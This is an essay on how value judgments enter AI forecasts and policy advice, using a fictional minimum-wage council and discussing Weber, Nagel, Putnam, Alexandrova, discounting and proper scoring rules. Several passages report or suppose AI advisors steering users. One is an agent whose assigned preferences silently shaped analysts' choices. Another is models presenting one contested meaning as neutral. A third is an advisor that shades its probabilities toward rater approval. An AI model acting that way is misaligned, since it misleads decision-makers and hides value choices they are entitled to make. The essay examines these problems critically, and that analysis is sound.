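# Value Judgments in AI Forecasts and Advice About Contested Futures

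## What counts as a value judgment, and why social scientists argued over it

People now ask AI systems what will happen if a law passes, a technology spreads or a government drops a policy, and they often disagree about which outcome would be good. An AI advisor, meaning an AI system that someone asks for a forecast, explanation or recommendation about a decision they must make, can get the facts wrong. It can also favor one outcome while appearing only to describe. This bias is hard to catch because later events don't expose it as they expose a bad forecast. Social scientists have faced a closely related problem. For more than a century, they have argued about whether a scholar who studies wages, poverty or democracy can report what happens without recommending what ought to happen. Reporting without recommending is usually called value freedom or value neutrality, and much of the argument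 has been about what those terms rule out.

### A council and its forecast

In a fictional example with made-up figures, a city council is thinking of raising the minimum wage from 15 to 20 dollars an hour. The city has 100,000 workers who earn less than 20 dollars an hour, and the council asks an AI advisor what the raise would do to them within two years. The advisor forecasts the net change in their jobs as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of -2,000 and a standard deviation of 2,500, where negative numbers are losses.

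The other job figures follow from those two. The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within about 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the 80% interval runs from -5,200 to +1,200 jobs. Zero change is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a net loss is 79%. A loss of 3,000 jobs is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a larger loss is 34%. The advisor also estimates that workers who keep their jobs gain 3,000 dollars a year on average, and that those who lose their jobs lose 32,000.

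How accurate AI forecasters are is a separate, empirical question. Even if nobody could improve on these numbers, two council members could accept all of them and still vote on opposite sides. One might think a raise for nearly everyone is worth the probable loss of a few thousand jobs. The other might think no city should raise the pay of most of its low-paid workers if the rest lose their livelihoods. A contested future is a possible outcome that people disagree about, whether over how likely it is, how good it is, or both. The raise is a contested future, and these two council members disagree only about how good it is.

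### The gap between "is" and "ought"

A value judgment is a claim or choice that depends on what someone holds to be good, bad, fair or important. "The city should raise the minimum wage" and "losing 2,000 jobs is unacceptable" are both value judgments. An advisor that reports a policy's effect on jobs after two years, but leaves out its effect on rents or school attendance after ten, also makes a value judgment by treating jobs as what matters. Max Weber, the German sociologist and economist whose essays still frame the debate, used the term more narrowly. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he used it for practical judgments that something people can influence is satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

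A claim about what people value is a factual claim. A pollster can check whether most residents want a higher minimum wage without wanting one herself. Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), uses this point from Weber against the old argument that social scientists must make value judgments because values are part of what they study.

Factual statements alone cannot establish what anyone should do. The argument "the raise will probably cost jobs, so the council should reject it" needs another premise, roughly that a probable loss of this size outweighs higher pay for everyone else, and labor-market data cannot supply it. As the sociologist Martyn Hammersley (2017) observes in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, people often leave such premises unstated, and anyone who rejects the premise can still challenge them. Value judgments still depend partly on facts. A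 council member who favors the raise might well stop supporting it after learning that the likely job loss was ten times larger than they had thought.

Forecasting depends on what philosophers call epistemic values, the standards for getting at the truth: accuracy, consistency, and scope (the range of cases a theory covers). Non-epistemic values are moral, political, economic or personal, such as fairness to the low-paid, the survival of small shops, or a party's chances at the next election. Weber never asked scientists to give up epistemic values, and Hammersley blames the phrase "value-free" for much of the belief that he did.

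The boundary between epistemic and non-epistemic values is disputed. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Elliott notes that there is no agreement on where aesthetic values belong, and that some philosophers doubt anyone can draw the line. One proposal is to count a value as epistemic when it promotes true beliefs. Elliott finds this clear in principle but hard to apply, because researchers may not know which values promote true beliefs until they have established what is true. Some cases in the wage forecast are still easy to classify. Checking the estimate against cities that have already raised their minimum wage serves an epistemic value, accuracy, while moving the mean toward zero because the council's majority wants the raise serves a non-epistemic one.

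### What Weber thought a scientist could settle

In 1904 Weber, Werner Sombart and Edgar Jaffé took over a journal, the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik*. They wanted to criticize legislation while keeping strictly to scientific methods. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber (1904) asked how one journal could do both, and he based his answer on the difference between ends and means.

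Given an end, a scientist can work out which means would achieve it and how likely they are to succeed. Showing that no available means would work is an indirect criticism of the end, at least under present conditions. A scientist can also trace the side effects of a means to estimate what people would lose, among other things they value, by pursuing the end. At the mean of the council's forecast, about 98,000 people gain 3,000 dollars a year each and 2,000 lose 32,000 each, if one treats the net change as a simple count of people who lose work. A scientist can work all this out without judging whether the exchange is a good one.

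Weber thought a scholar could also spell out the ideas behind an end, test them for consistency, and identify the ultimate standards they rest on. Suppose a council member supports raising the minimum wage on the principle that the city should put its poorest residents first. An analyst can point out that the people who lose their jobs may end up the poorest. The member must then decide whether the principle was really about the poorest or about low-paid workers as a group. The analyst cannot settle that question, because in Weber's view the choice among ultimate standards belongs to conscience. He added that inaction also sacrifices some values to others, so leaving the minimum wage at 15 dollars is no more neutral than raising it.

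Weber knew that on some practical questions, such as factory inspection and poor relief, everyone seems to share the end and only the means are in doubt. He thought this agreement broke down when the discussion moved from particular services to broad social policy, where people's whole outlooks conflict. He also didn't think compromise avoided the problem. The middle course, he wrote, is not truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the extreme party ideals of right or left. A wage of $17.50 might be good politics, but an advisor that recommended it because it was halfway between two proposals would still be making a value judgment.

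Weber's test for the factual part was whether someone with different ideals would have to accept it. A sound proof in social science should convince even a reader from a distant culture (his example was China) who has no feeling for the author's moral commitments. By the same test, council members who support the raise and those who oppose it should be able to check the job forecast and reach the same conclusion about it.

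Two parts of this account look too strong. Weber held that reason cannot rank ultimate values. Hammersley replies that this is true only if "reason" means strict deduction from premises beyond all doubt; people do give each other better and worse reasons for putting one value ahead of another. Hammersley also thinks the slogan "science handles means, not ends" is misleading, because people make value judgments about means too. A council might find that exempting young workers from the raise would save jobs and still reject the exemption as unfair. Both corrections are compatible with the narrower claim that evidence about consequences cannot by itself settle what those consequences are worth.

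### Value relevance

Weber thought that scientists could not approach the world without values. Any event, he argued, has endlessly many features and causes, and the facts alone don't determine which are worth knowing. People study a small part because it bears on something they care about. Weber called this value relevance, meaning that values determine what is worth studying but not what the study finds. The council's forecast covers jobs among 100,000 low-paid workers because somebody cares what happens to them. People in a different city, or in the same city in another decade, might have asked about restaurant prices instead.

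Value relevance does not imply approval. Weber remarked that prostitution is a cultural phenomenon just as much as religion or money, because all three touch on human interests. Value relevance also does not make results true for some people and false for others. Someone with no interest in wages can ignore the forecast, but that lack of interest is no reason to dispute the 34%. Hammersley gives poverty and social mobility as examples. People of very different politics want to know how much of each there is and why it changes. A neutral researcher faced with rival definitions of "poverty" should work out what each implies for the findings, without promoting one as the only valid one.

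Whether the separation holds in practice is central to the debate. Schurz defends it with an idea from the theory of causation called screening off. If one cause affects an outcome only through a second cause, the first has no further influence once the second is fixed. Commercial interests may lead a research team to ask which antidepressants work best, but once the team has stated that question precisely, the best method for answering it depends only on what is likely to yield a true answer. That answer may hurt the sponsor if the drugs turn out to do little. Elliott disagrees, citing a body of work in which values that influence the choice of questions also shape the conclusions. Both can be right, because Schurz's argument is about how a given question is answered, and many of the worries are about which questions get asked. If researchers studied only drugs and never talking therapy,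 for example, doctors would have a lopsided picture even if every study were sound.

Hammersley, who defends Weber on most other points, concedes that Weber never dealt very effectively with how researchers should choose their value-relevance frameworks. Critics have long complained that scholars paid by governments and companies call their work neutral. Hammersley answers that these scholars are at fault for taking up some frameworks and neglecting others. Weber had seen a mild form of this at his own journal, the *Archiv*. Most of its regular contributors wanted to protect workers' welfare, which gave it what he called a "character" even though it invited all parties to contribute. He accepted this character but warned that editors would threaten free analysis if they deliberately chose contributors from one side.

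### The quarrel in the Verein für Socialpolitik

The dispute became public in 1909 inside the Verein für Socialpolitik, an association that reform-minded German economists had founded in the early 1870s. After tension that had been building since the 1890s, Weber and Sombart attacked colleagues who presented political ideals as findings of economics. Gustav Schmoller, the Verein's most prominent figure, took the other side and saw economics as an ethical science. The Verein existed to improve social conditions by advising on legislation, and he thought that economics without value judgments would have nothing to offer a country with pressing social problems.

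Weber admitted that Schmoller's position had made sense for his generation. Forty years earlier, many economists had believed that only one view on practical politics was ultimately correct, and they drew on a fairly simple idea of justice. Weber argued that this agreement was gone by 1917, and that professors who preached were presenting a mix of personal ideals with the authority of science. He also argued that anyone who lets professors advocate in lectures should, in fairness, let every party do so, yet Schmoller had declared "Marxists and Manchesterites" (the latter were free-market liberals) unfit for academic posts. Weber would have let an anarchist teach law, because someone who doubts the validity of all law may notice assumptions that other jurists miss.

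Weber's own record was mixed. Hauke Janssen's *Max Weber as a Political Economist* (2020) describes a young professor who came to economics largely for political reasons and openly made value judgments in his lectures. In his inaugural lecture at Freiburg in 1895, Weber called the physical and mental habits of Polish farm workers "inferior" and argued for a policy to protect German settlement in the east. He was presenting a ranking as an observation, which is close to what he later accused others of doing. But Janssen finds that Weber already separated value judgments sharply from analysis in his lecture notes from 1895 to 1899, and that he did so to be clear about his political goals, not to suppress them.

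### The rule against preaching from the lectern

Weber gave the rule its best-known form in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture in Munich in 1917. He told the students that a speaker at a political meeting has a duty to take sides and uses words as weapons, but that using the same words in a lecture hall would be an outrage. He said a teacher whose subject is democracy should compare its forms, work out how each affects people's lives, compare them with undemocratic systems, and help students reach the point where they can take a position based on their own ideals.

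Weber's reasons had to do with power as well as logic. Students have to attend lectures for the sake of their careers, and they can't answer back. A professor who wants to campaign can do so in the press or at public meetings, where opponents can reply. Weber thought a teacher's first task was to make students face "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts that embarrass their own party, and he held that every party has some. For supporters of the council's raise, the inconvenient fact is the 79% chance of a net loss, while for opponents it is the 3,000-dollar gain for the great majority.

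Weber also saw that a teacher could easily obey the rule in form and break it in substance. The most unfair way to push a political position, he warned, is to "let the facts speak for themselves", because a selection of true statements can imply a recommendation that nobody has to defend. He also preferred openly passionate professors to cool ones. Listeners could hear the passion and allow for it, but they lost track of which statements were facts and which were exhortations when a lecturer delivered both in the same dispassionate voice. An AI advisor that moved from the job forecast to a remark about "responsible" wage policy without changing tone would create the same confusion.

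An AI advisor is only partly comparable to a professor. The captive-audience argument is weaker for AI because council members, unlike students facing an exam, can question the advisor, consult a different one, or ignore it. Weber's point about expertise still applies, since skill at estimating how many jobs a policy will eliminate does not qualify anyone to decide how many job losses the policy is worth.

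Weber acknowledged that the rule itself had no scientific proof. Whether teachers should voice their values depends on what one thinks universities are for, and he regarded that as a value question on which serious people differed. He treated whether evidence can establish a value judgment as a separate, logical question, and his answer was a flat no. At a minimum, he demanded that all teachers, including Schmoller's allies, make clear to their students and themselves which statements were factual and which were evaluations.

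### The objection from critical theory

A second dispute began in the 1960s, when critical theorists, who drew on Marx and Hegel, challenged the ideal of neutrality itself. Jürgen Habermas argued that scientists inevitably serve some interests, so the only real question is which ones. Max Horkheimer and others went further and argued that claims of neutrality disguised research that was bound to take sides. Hammersley concedes that mid-century social scientists often claimed to be neutral and then made recommendations as though these followed from the data, usually because they assumed a consensus on values. But he replies that failing to meet a standard does not show that the standard is impossible or wrong.

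The objection is strongest when applied to the choice of topics and terms, where Weber had already conceded most of the point. It is weaker against a particular estimate, because whether the city loses more than 3,000 of those jobs does not depend on who paid for the wage forecast or why.

### The value-free ideal and its versions

A third debate, among English-speaking philosophers from the 1950s on, produced the standard definition of the value-free ideal. Heather Douglas, in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, described it as the view that the judgments scientists make when evaluating and accepting results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". The ideal allows epistemic values in these judgments, and non-epistemic values in decisions about what to study and how to use the results. Douglas stated the ideal in order to reject it,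 and Elliott reports that most philosophers of science now reject it too.

Elliott argues that the value-free ideal is really several ideals, some stricter than others. They differ over which values to exclude, from which parts of the work, and whether anyone expects full success. The physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi may have held a very strict version, in which scientific promise alone should guide even the choice of basic research projects. The philosophers Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga defend a narrower version that covers only drawing inferences from evidence. They think scientists can never make their conclusions wholly value-free but should still try to make them less value-laden than they would otherwise be. A third version, which Elliott finds in work by Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, excludes only the scientist's personal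 values. An advisor following this version could use the council's values wherever a judgment required some, as long as it kept its own out.

By this standard, even Douglas keeps a kind of value-free ideal. She holds that social and ethical values should not affect how strong one judges the evidence to be. They matter in deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, since accepting a false claim can do harm (philosophers call this inductive risk). For the council, this means values should not affect the 79% figure, but saying "the raise will cost jobs" would require deciding how much doubt is tolerable. Elliott concludes that outside philosophy it would be clearer to discuss how to manage values than to ask whether work is value-free. That seems right for AI advisors, since "is it neutral?" has no useful answer until someone specifies which values and which step of the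 work.

### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

Nearly everyone since Weber has held that forecasters cannot keep non-epistemic values out of the choice of what to study. Schurz holds that forecasters can keep those values out of the weighing of evidence, but his critics disagree with him and with one another.

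Whether researchers should keep value judgments out of their work is a separate question from whether they can. Someone might think exclusion is possible but wrong, for instance because a forecaster who ignores the harm a mistake would do is being careless. Someone else might think complete exclusion is impossible but still worth attempting, as Menon and Stegenga do. Any answer is itself a value judgment, as Weber admitted about his own rule for what professors should say in lectures.

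Weber proposed two duties for writers in his journal when values remained in their work. They were to keep readers aware of the standards behind every evaluation, and to mark exactly where they stopped investigating and began evaluating. In the council's case, the advisor reaches that point after estimating how many jobs the raise would eliminate, when he or she starts weighing those losses against the higher pay. Gunnar Myrdal, the Swedish economist, later asked researchers to state their value premises openly.

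## Choosing the question, the outcome measures and the words

Before the council can read a forecast that its low-paid workers will probably have 2,000 fewer jobs, somebody has to choose a policy to ask about, something to compare it with, a period, a group of people and a measure. Data scientists call this problem formulation, which means turning a practical goal into a question that data can answer. Weber's concept of value relevance applies to these choices, and they can decide which side of the council a true answer helps.

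### Which future, compared with what

The council asked about raising the minimum wage to 20 dollars, but it could have asked about a wage subsidy funded by city taxes or a raise that exempts teenagers. An advisor that forecasts the drawbacks of only one option makes that option look worse than the others, because it leaves out their drawbacks.

AI forecasting adds pressure to choose questions that someone can later mark right or wrong, because developers test forecasters on them. Critics complain that decision-makers often need answers to different questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that writes test questions automatically. They class "unambiguously resolvable" as a primary quality of a good question and "decision-relevant" as a secondary one, on the grounds that usefulness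 depends on who is deciding. Their system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, nearly all about events in the last months of 2025. The largest group concerns regulation and policy, and the examples they print from it all ask whether an institution will act by some date. One asks whether a British sentencing bill will become law by the end of the year, but none asks how such a law would affect crime. Some other tests have even less bearing on decisions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, mentions questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

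This is reasonable for measuring skill, since nobody can score a forecaster on a vague question. It becomes a problem if it carries over into advice. A payroll count after two years is much easier to check than whether a parent who no longer needs a second job sees more of her children, so an advisor built around checkable questions might settle on the payroll count without anyone having judged it more important. Bosse and colleagues say that conditional questions ("If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?") would be especially valuable for decisions, and they suggest them as future work. Those are also hard to score, because if the council votes the raise down, nobody will observe what it would have done.

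The baseline is also a choice. The figure of 2,000 fewer jobs compares the raise with keeping the minimum at 15 dollars. Suppose that without the raise, the number of low-paid jobs would grow by 3,000 over the two years. One council member could then truthfully say that there will be 1,000 more of these jobs after the raise, and another that there will be 2,000 fewer because of it. Keeping 15 dollars is the right baseline for the vote, because the council cannot choose to keep present conditions. Even an unchanged minimum would lose buying power. With inflation at 3% a year, 15 dollars will buy in two years what about 14.14 dollars buys now.

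AI systems can use the wrong baseline, and the error is easy to miss. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) to write code that predicts outcomes from past records. In one task, child-welfare workers wanted to know which children would be at high risk if nobody investigated. But the records included children whom officials had investigated and helped. A program trained on all the records estimates risk under past practice, so it can rate a child as safe who was safe only because someone stepped in. One remedy is to train only on children whom nobody investigated, which works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome.

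Without a hint, the six older models targeted the right quantity in none of their child-welfare or health-care responses and in 20% of their job-training responses. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of job-training responses. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how interventions change outcomes and how officials would use the predictions, the newer models targeted the right quantity in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Even without a hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but left it in the code, and most of those responses included a warning to the user. The study covers one kind of error, on synthetic or altered data, so the percentages may not apply to real agencies.

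This error is epistemic because there is a correct target once the workers have said what they want to know. Schurz's screening-off argument applies here, since values set the purpose and the purpose then determines the method. But the purpose isn't in the data, so a model that infers it may get it wrong.

### Over what period

The council's forecast stops at two years. Restaurants may take longer than that to replace cashiers with ordering screens, and children who grow up with a little more money may not show the benefit for twenty years. A longer forecast could include both effects, but the forecaster would then have to decide how much a distant dollar should count today.

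Economists answer with a discount rate. Many derive it from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the yearly discount rate, so a loss of V dollars in t years counts today as V/(1 + r)ᵗ. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is how much less a benefit counts each year merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

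The best-known dispute over these terms concerns climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3%, that gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models of climate and the economy, objected in 2007. His model used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of 2% gives 5.5%. Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions and Nordhaus for modest cuts that grew over time, and much of the difference came from the discount rate. At 1.5%, a loss of 1 million dollars in 50 years counts as about 475,000 dollars today. At 5%, it counts as about 87,000. Even if everyone agrees about the damage, a government should therefore spend 200,000 dollars now to prevent it at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

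Only g is plainly empirical. Whether people born later should count for less is an ethical question, and Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Stern broadly agreed. His 0.1% allows for the chance that humanity dies out, so it is a factual guess. η is both ethical and empirical. It sets how much a gain to richer people should count relative to a loss to poorer ones, but economists also try to estimate it from how people save and insure themselves.

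Nordhaus wanted the whole discount rate to match the returns that investors earn, and he picked δ and η to fit. This ties the rate to evidence, but it also assumes that how people trade off their own money over time is the right guide to how they should treat people who don't exist yet, and market data cannot establish that. The economist Partha Dasgupta and other critics pointed out that Stern's values, in simple models, imply that people today should save a far larger share of their income than any society does.

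The choice of discount rate hardly matters over the council's two years, because a dollar at the end of that period counts as 97 cents today at 1.5% and 91 cents at 5%. An advisor forecasting effects over decades should state all three terms and show the answer under at least two rates.

### For whom, and by which measure

The forecast covers the 100,000 workers who earn less than 20 dollars. It leaves out their customers, the owners of small shops, and people earning just over 20 dollars whose pay might also rise. A net loss of 2,000 jobs could mean that 2,000 people lose work and nobody finds any, or that 6,000 lose it and 4,000 others find it. The calculations below use the count from the original example, in which 2,000 workers lose their jobs and 98,000 keep them.

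| Measure | What an advisor could truthfully report | Who would cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2,000 fewer | Opponents |
| Total pay | 294 million dollars gained and 64 million lost each year, for a net gain of 230 million | Supporters |
| The worst-off | Each worker who loses a job loses 32,000 dollars a year | Opponents |
| Hours | Some workers could earn the same weekly pay in less time | Either side |
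| Prices | Probably higher where low-paid labor is a large share of costs | Opponents |

Each side can even cite favorable odds from the same bell curve. There is a 79% chance that jobs fall, but the chance that total pay rises is above 99% if the average gains and losses stay the same whatever happens to jobs. Total pay falls only if the city loses more than about 8,570 jobs, which is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. At that point, the losses averaging 32,000 dollars cancel the gains averaging 3,000.

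Adding up total pay assumes that a dollar lost by someone newly out of work matters no more than a dollar gained by someone still employed, even though total pay looks like the most complete measure. On these figures, a council member should oppose the raise if they think a lost dollar matters more than about 4.6 times as much as a gained one (294 divided by 64). This is the same question that lies behind η, applied to people alive today.

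"The worst-off" also needs a definition. If it means the single worst-placed worker, the raise probably does harm. If it means the lowest-paid tenth of the 100,000 workers, the answer depends on whom employers lay off. If layoffs are spread evenly across the 100,000, 200 people in that tenth lose a total of $6.4 million a year and the other 9,800 gain $29.4 million. If all the layoffs fall in that tenth, 2,000 people lose $64 million and the other 8,000 gain $24 million.

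A worker whose hours fall may be better or worse off. Someone who works 40 hours a week at 15 dollars an hour earns 600 dollars, and so does someone who works 30 hours at 20 dollars. If the raise moves a worker from the first schedule to the second, the number of jobs stays the same but hours fall by a quarter. Whether she is better off depends on whether she wanted the ten free hours. Measuring prices would also account for customers, whom the forecast ignores. They include low-paid workers who buy lunch in the same restaurants that employ them.

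People who agree on the aim can also choose a poor measure of it. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used health-care algorithm that relied on predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because spending did not track need equally well in the two groups. The number of jobs is likewise a poor measure of how low-paid workers are doing if the raise changes hours or pay more than it changes employment.

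An advisor that favors one outcome measure can lead people to choose it without anyone noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 analysts an AI coding agent and asked them to evaluate a program for a farming cooperative. At each step, the researchers had flipped a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favor. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one step as the choice between measuring crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent. The analysts followed the agent on 86% of their analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance, and Zhang and Coston report 92% for the choice of outcome measure alone. The options the agent was assigned to favor in the analysis were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations to expand or end the program, while always guessing the more common recommendation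 would have been right 61% of the time. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Because both options were defensible, a reviewer could not have identified any of those choices as an error.

### Words that describe and judge

After choosing its measures, an advisor still has to describe the results. Many of the available words are thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once. An advisor that calls an arrangement "exploitation" states that one party gains from another and also condemns the arrangement.

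The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that scientists can separate describing something from evaluating it. He distinguished characterizing judgments, which state how far something fits a described type, from appraising judgments, which express approval or disapproval of it. In his example, a physiologist who finds too few red blood cells in an animal characterizes it as anemic. If she adds that anemia is undesirable, she is making an appraisal, and a colleague can accept the finding without it. Nagel admitted that many terms in social science mix the two kinds of judgment and that separating them can be hard, but he saw no reason to think it impossible.

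Hilary Putnam rejected this kind of separation in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He thought fact and value were entangled in words like "cruel". The descriptive part of "cruel" can't be isolated as "causing great suffering", because surgeons caused great suffering before anesthesia and were not usually cruel. Someone can also be cruel without causing obvious pain, for instance by deliberately leading a talented young person to waste the talent. Putnam argued that one has to understand the evaluation behind the word to know which acts it covers.

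Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, extended the point from single words to whole findings. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she uses "mixed claim" for an empirical generalization about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. Researchers can test the mixed claim "unemployment lowers well-being" only after someone has decided what it is for a life to go well. She explains in LSE's *Value-Added Science* that philosophers had already found other ways for values to enter science, such as deciding how much evidence is enough, but that none fit mixed claims. The value judgment in a mixed claim is part of the definition, so more evidence doesn't remove it.

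Alexandrova would keep mixed claims. In the 3:16 interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she calls the demand for neutral concepts "hopeless" for the social, environmental and medical sciences, which study things like health and sustainability. Researchers could redefine well-being as a score on a questionnaire, but a council would care about the score only if it was related to how well people's lives were going. She recommends that researchers state the value assumptions in a measure, check whether the finding holds when people with different values define the term, and consult the people affected. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she says the field's legitimacy depends on making the value judgments openly, with the relevant parties included and with attention to conflicts between values, rather than on getting well-being "right".

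Three phrases from debates about wages show how far Nagel's separation goes.

Nagel is right about "job destruction," which is the easiest case. Labor economists use it as a technical term for the jobs lost at workplaces that shrink or close, without subtracting the jobs gained elsewhere. The council's figure is a net change, so "the raise will destroy 2,000 jobs" is inaccurate as well as loaded. "There will be about 2,000 fewer jobs than without the raise" keeps all the information without suggesting violence.

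Suppose jobs fall after the raise and then return to their old number. Calling this a "recovery" treats the old situation as healthy, and a council member who thinks the old wages were the problem would disagree. The word is also vague, because a return to the old number is different from a return to the old rate of growth. An advisor can say "the number of jobs is back to its level before the raise" without losing any information, so Nagel's separation works here too.

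"Living wage" has a descriptive meaning once someone has specified a household and a list of what it needs. At 2,000 hours a year, a worker on 20 dollars an hour earns 40,000 dollars before tax, which covers a list costing 38,000 but not one costing 42,000. Deciding whether the list includes savings, or a separate bedroom for each child, means deciding what a decent life requires. "20 dollars covers this list" is still a purely factual statement, as Nagel could point out, but the council wanted to know whether people could live decently on the wage, and answering that requires judging what belongs on the list. Alexandrova's approach is therefore better here than deleting the phrase. Under that approach, the report keeps "living wage", publishes the list, and shows whether the answer changes under lists that other people would draw up.

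Putnam's argument is less damaging to forecasts than it first appears, because an advisor rarely needs to capture everything a thick term means. It needs only a factual sentence that serves the decision, and it can usually find one, though choosing among such sentences is still a value judgment.

### When a model picks the meaning

A council member who asks an AI advisor whether 20 dollars is a living wage, and gets a plain "yes", has accepted somebody's list of what a living wage must cover without seeing it. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases like this, where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings and skips the debate people would normally have about it. They call it "normative smuggling" when the model also presents its choice as neutral or inevitable. In one of their examples, a manager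 asks which applicant is the most qualified, which could refer to productivity, leadership or working well with colleagues. The model picks a stand-in for "qualified" and names a candidate, and the manager may think the answer is an objective assessment.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people settle on one reading of ambiguous language all the time. They think language models are different because many people ask the same few systems, users tend to treat a polished reply as the final answer, and there is usually no named author or way to appeal. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models settle on one reading, but it draws on experiments by others. In one, several models applied the same written principles and disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. They add that agreement among the models would not be reassuring, since it could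 make one reading look like the only one.

They also accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and they see a drawback in spelling out every term. Groups sometimes cooperate because a shared word is vague. Five council members might all support "a living wage" until an advisor shows them that each has a different list in mind of what it should cover. Losing that agreement may matter for a slogan, but it seems worth accepting for a vote on a particular number, because the ordinance will have to name a figure anyway.

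### A procedure for the council's advisor

These points suggest four steps for an advisor to take at the start of its work.

1. List the rival measures before estimating anything, along with the baseline, the period and the people covered. For the raise, the list would include jobs, total pay, the worst-off, hours and prices, each against keeping the minimum at 15 dollars. If effects run over decades, add the discount rate and its terms.

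2. Let the council choose, and let it choose before it sees results, so that nobody picks a measure for the answer it gives. The advisor should describe the options without recommending one, given how readily the analysts in the farming experiment adopted whatever their agent favored. Turner's advice to analysts is also useful here: have the AI make its choices explicit and say why a competent person might choose differently.

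3. Report at least one measure that each side cares about, even if the majority asked for only one. A report on jobs alone or on total pay alone would be accurate and would still argue for one side. People with no seat on the council, such as teenagers looking for a first job, may care about something that neither side raised, so the advisor should also say whom its measures leave out.

4. Replace thick terms where a plain description will do, and define them where it won't. "Job destruction" becomes "fewer jobs than without the raise", and "recovery" becomes a return to a stated number of jobs by a stated date. "Living wage" stays, next to the list of goods behind it and the cost of at least one rival list.

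## Keeping the probability estimate free of preference

Once the council has settled what to ask, the advisor has to estimate probabilities, such as the 34% chance that the city will lose more than 3,000 low-paid jobs because of the raise. Preference could affect that estimate in two ways. The advisor could report something other than what it believes, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Or it could report what it believes, but slanted evidence had shaped the belief. Forecasters have a good remedy for misreporting, at least in theory, but a slanted belief is harder to fix and often harder to notice.

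### Why honest reporting gets the best expected score

The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a measure of accuracy on which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what it believes. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An advisor that reports a 34% chance of the city losing more than 3,000 jobs scores 0.66² = 0.4356 if that happens and 0.34² = 0.1156 if it doesn't.

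Suppose the advisor believes the probability is p but reports q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which multiplies out to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the advisor's belief, so the advisor's report can't change it. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest at q = p, whatever the advisor's opinion of minimum wages.

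Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between report and outcome, an advisor that believes 34% and reports q would have an expected penalty of 0.34 + 0.32q, which is lowest when q is 0%.

### What a small lean costs

The Brier score also gives little protection against a small lean. If the advisor believes 34% and reports 29%, the same formula gives an expected score of 0.2269 instead of 0.2244, which is worse by only 0.0025. On the council's bell curve, that change is equivalent to moving the mean from 2,000 lost jobs to about 1,600, which lowers the chance of a net loss from 79% to 74%. A wavering council member might well care about that difference. If training also rewarded something besides accuracy, such as raters' approval, even a small gain in approval could outweigh the 0.0025 penalty.

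An evaluator could still catch the lean by checking how often the events happen. If the true chance is 34% on each of n independent questions and the advisor reports 29%, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.34 × 0.66 / n). For the five-point gap to equal two standard errors, n has to be 4 × 0.2244 / 0.0025, or about 360. Even with 360 questions, there is only about an even chance that the observed gap will be that large. Comparing Brier scores is less sensitive. Even an evaluator who had the honest forecasts to compare with the shaded ones would need about 1,440 questions for the expected difference in scores to equal two standard errors.

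Nobody has 360 resolved questions about city minimum wages. Evaluators could pool wage questions with questions about elections and share prices, but a bias on wages might then disappear in the average or cancel out against an opposite bias on another topic.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI forecasters are now good enough that a council might take their accuracy as a sign of neutrality. The best-known comparison with people is ForecastBench, a test that includes forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically level with them. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Tests comparing each system's accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave p-values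 from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data could not rule out equal skill.

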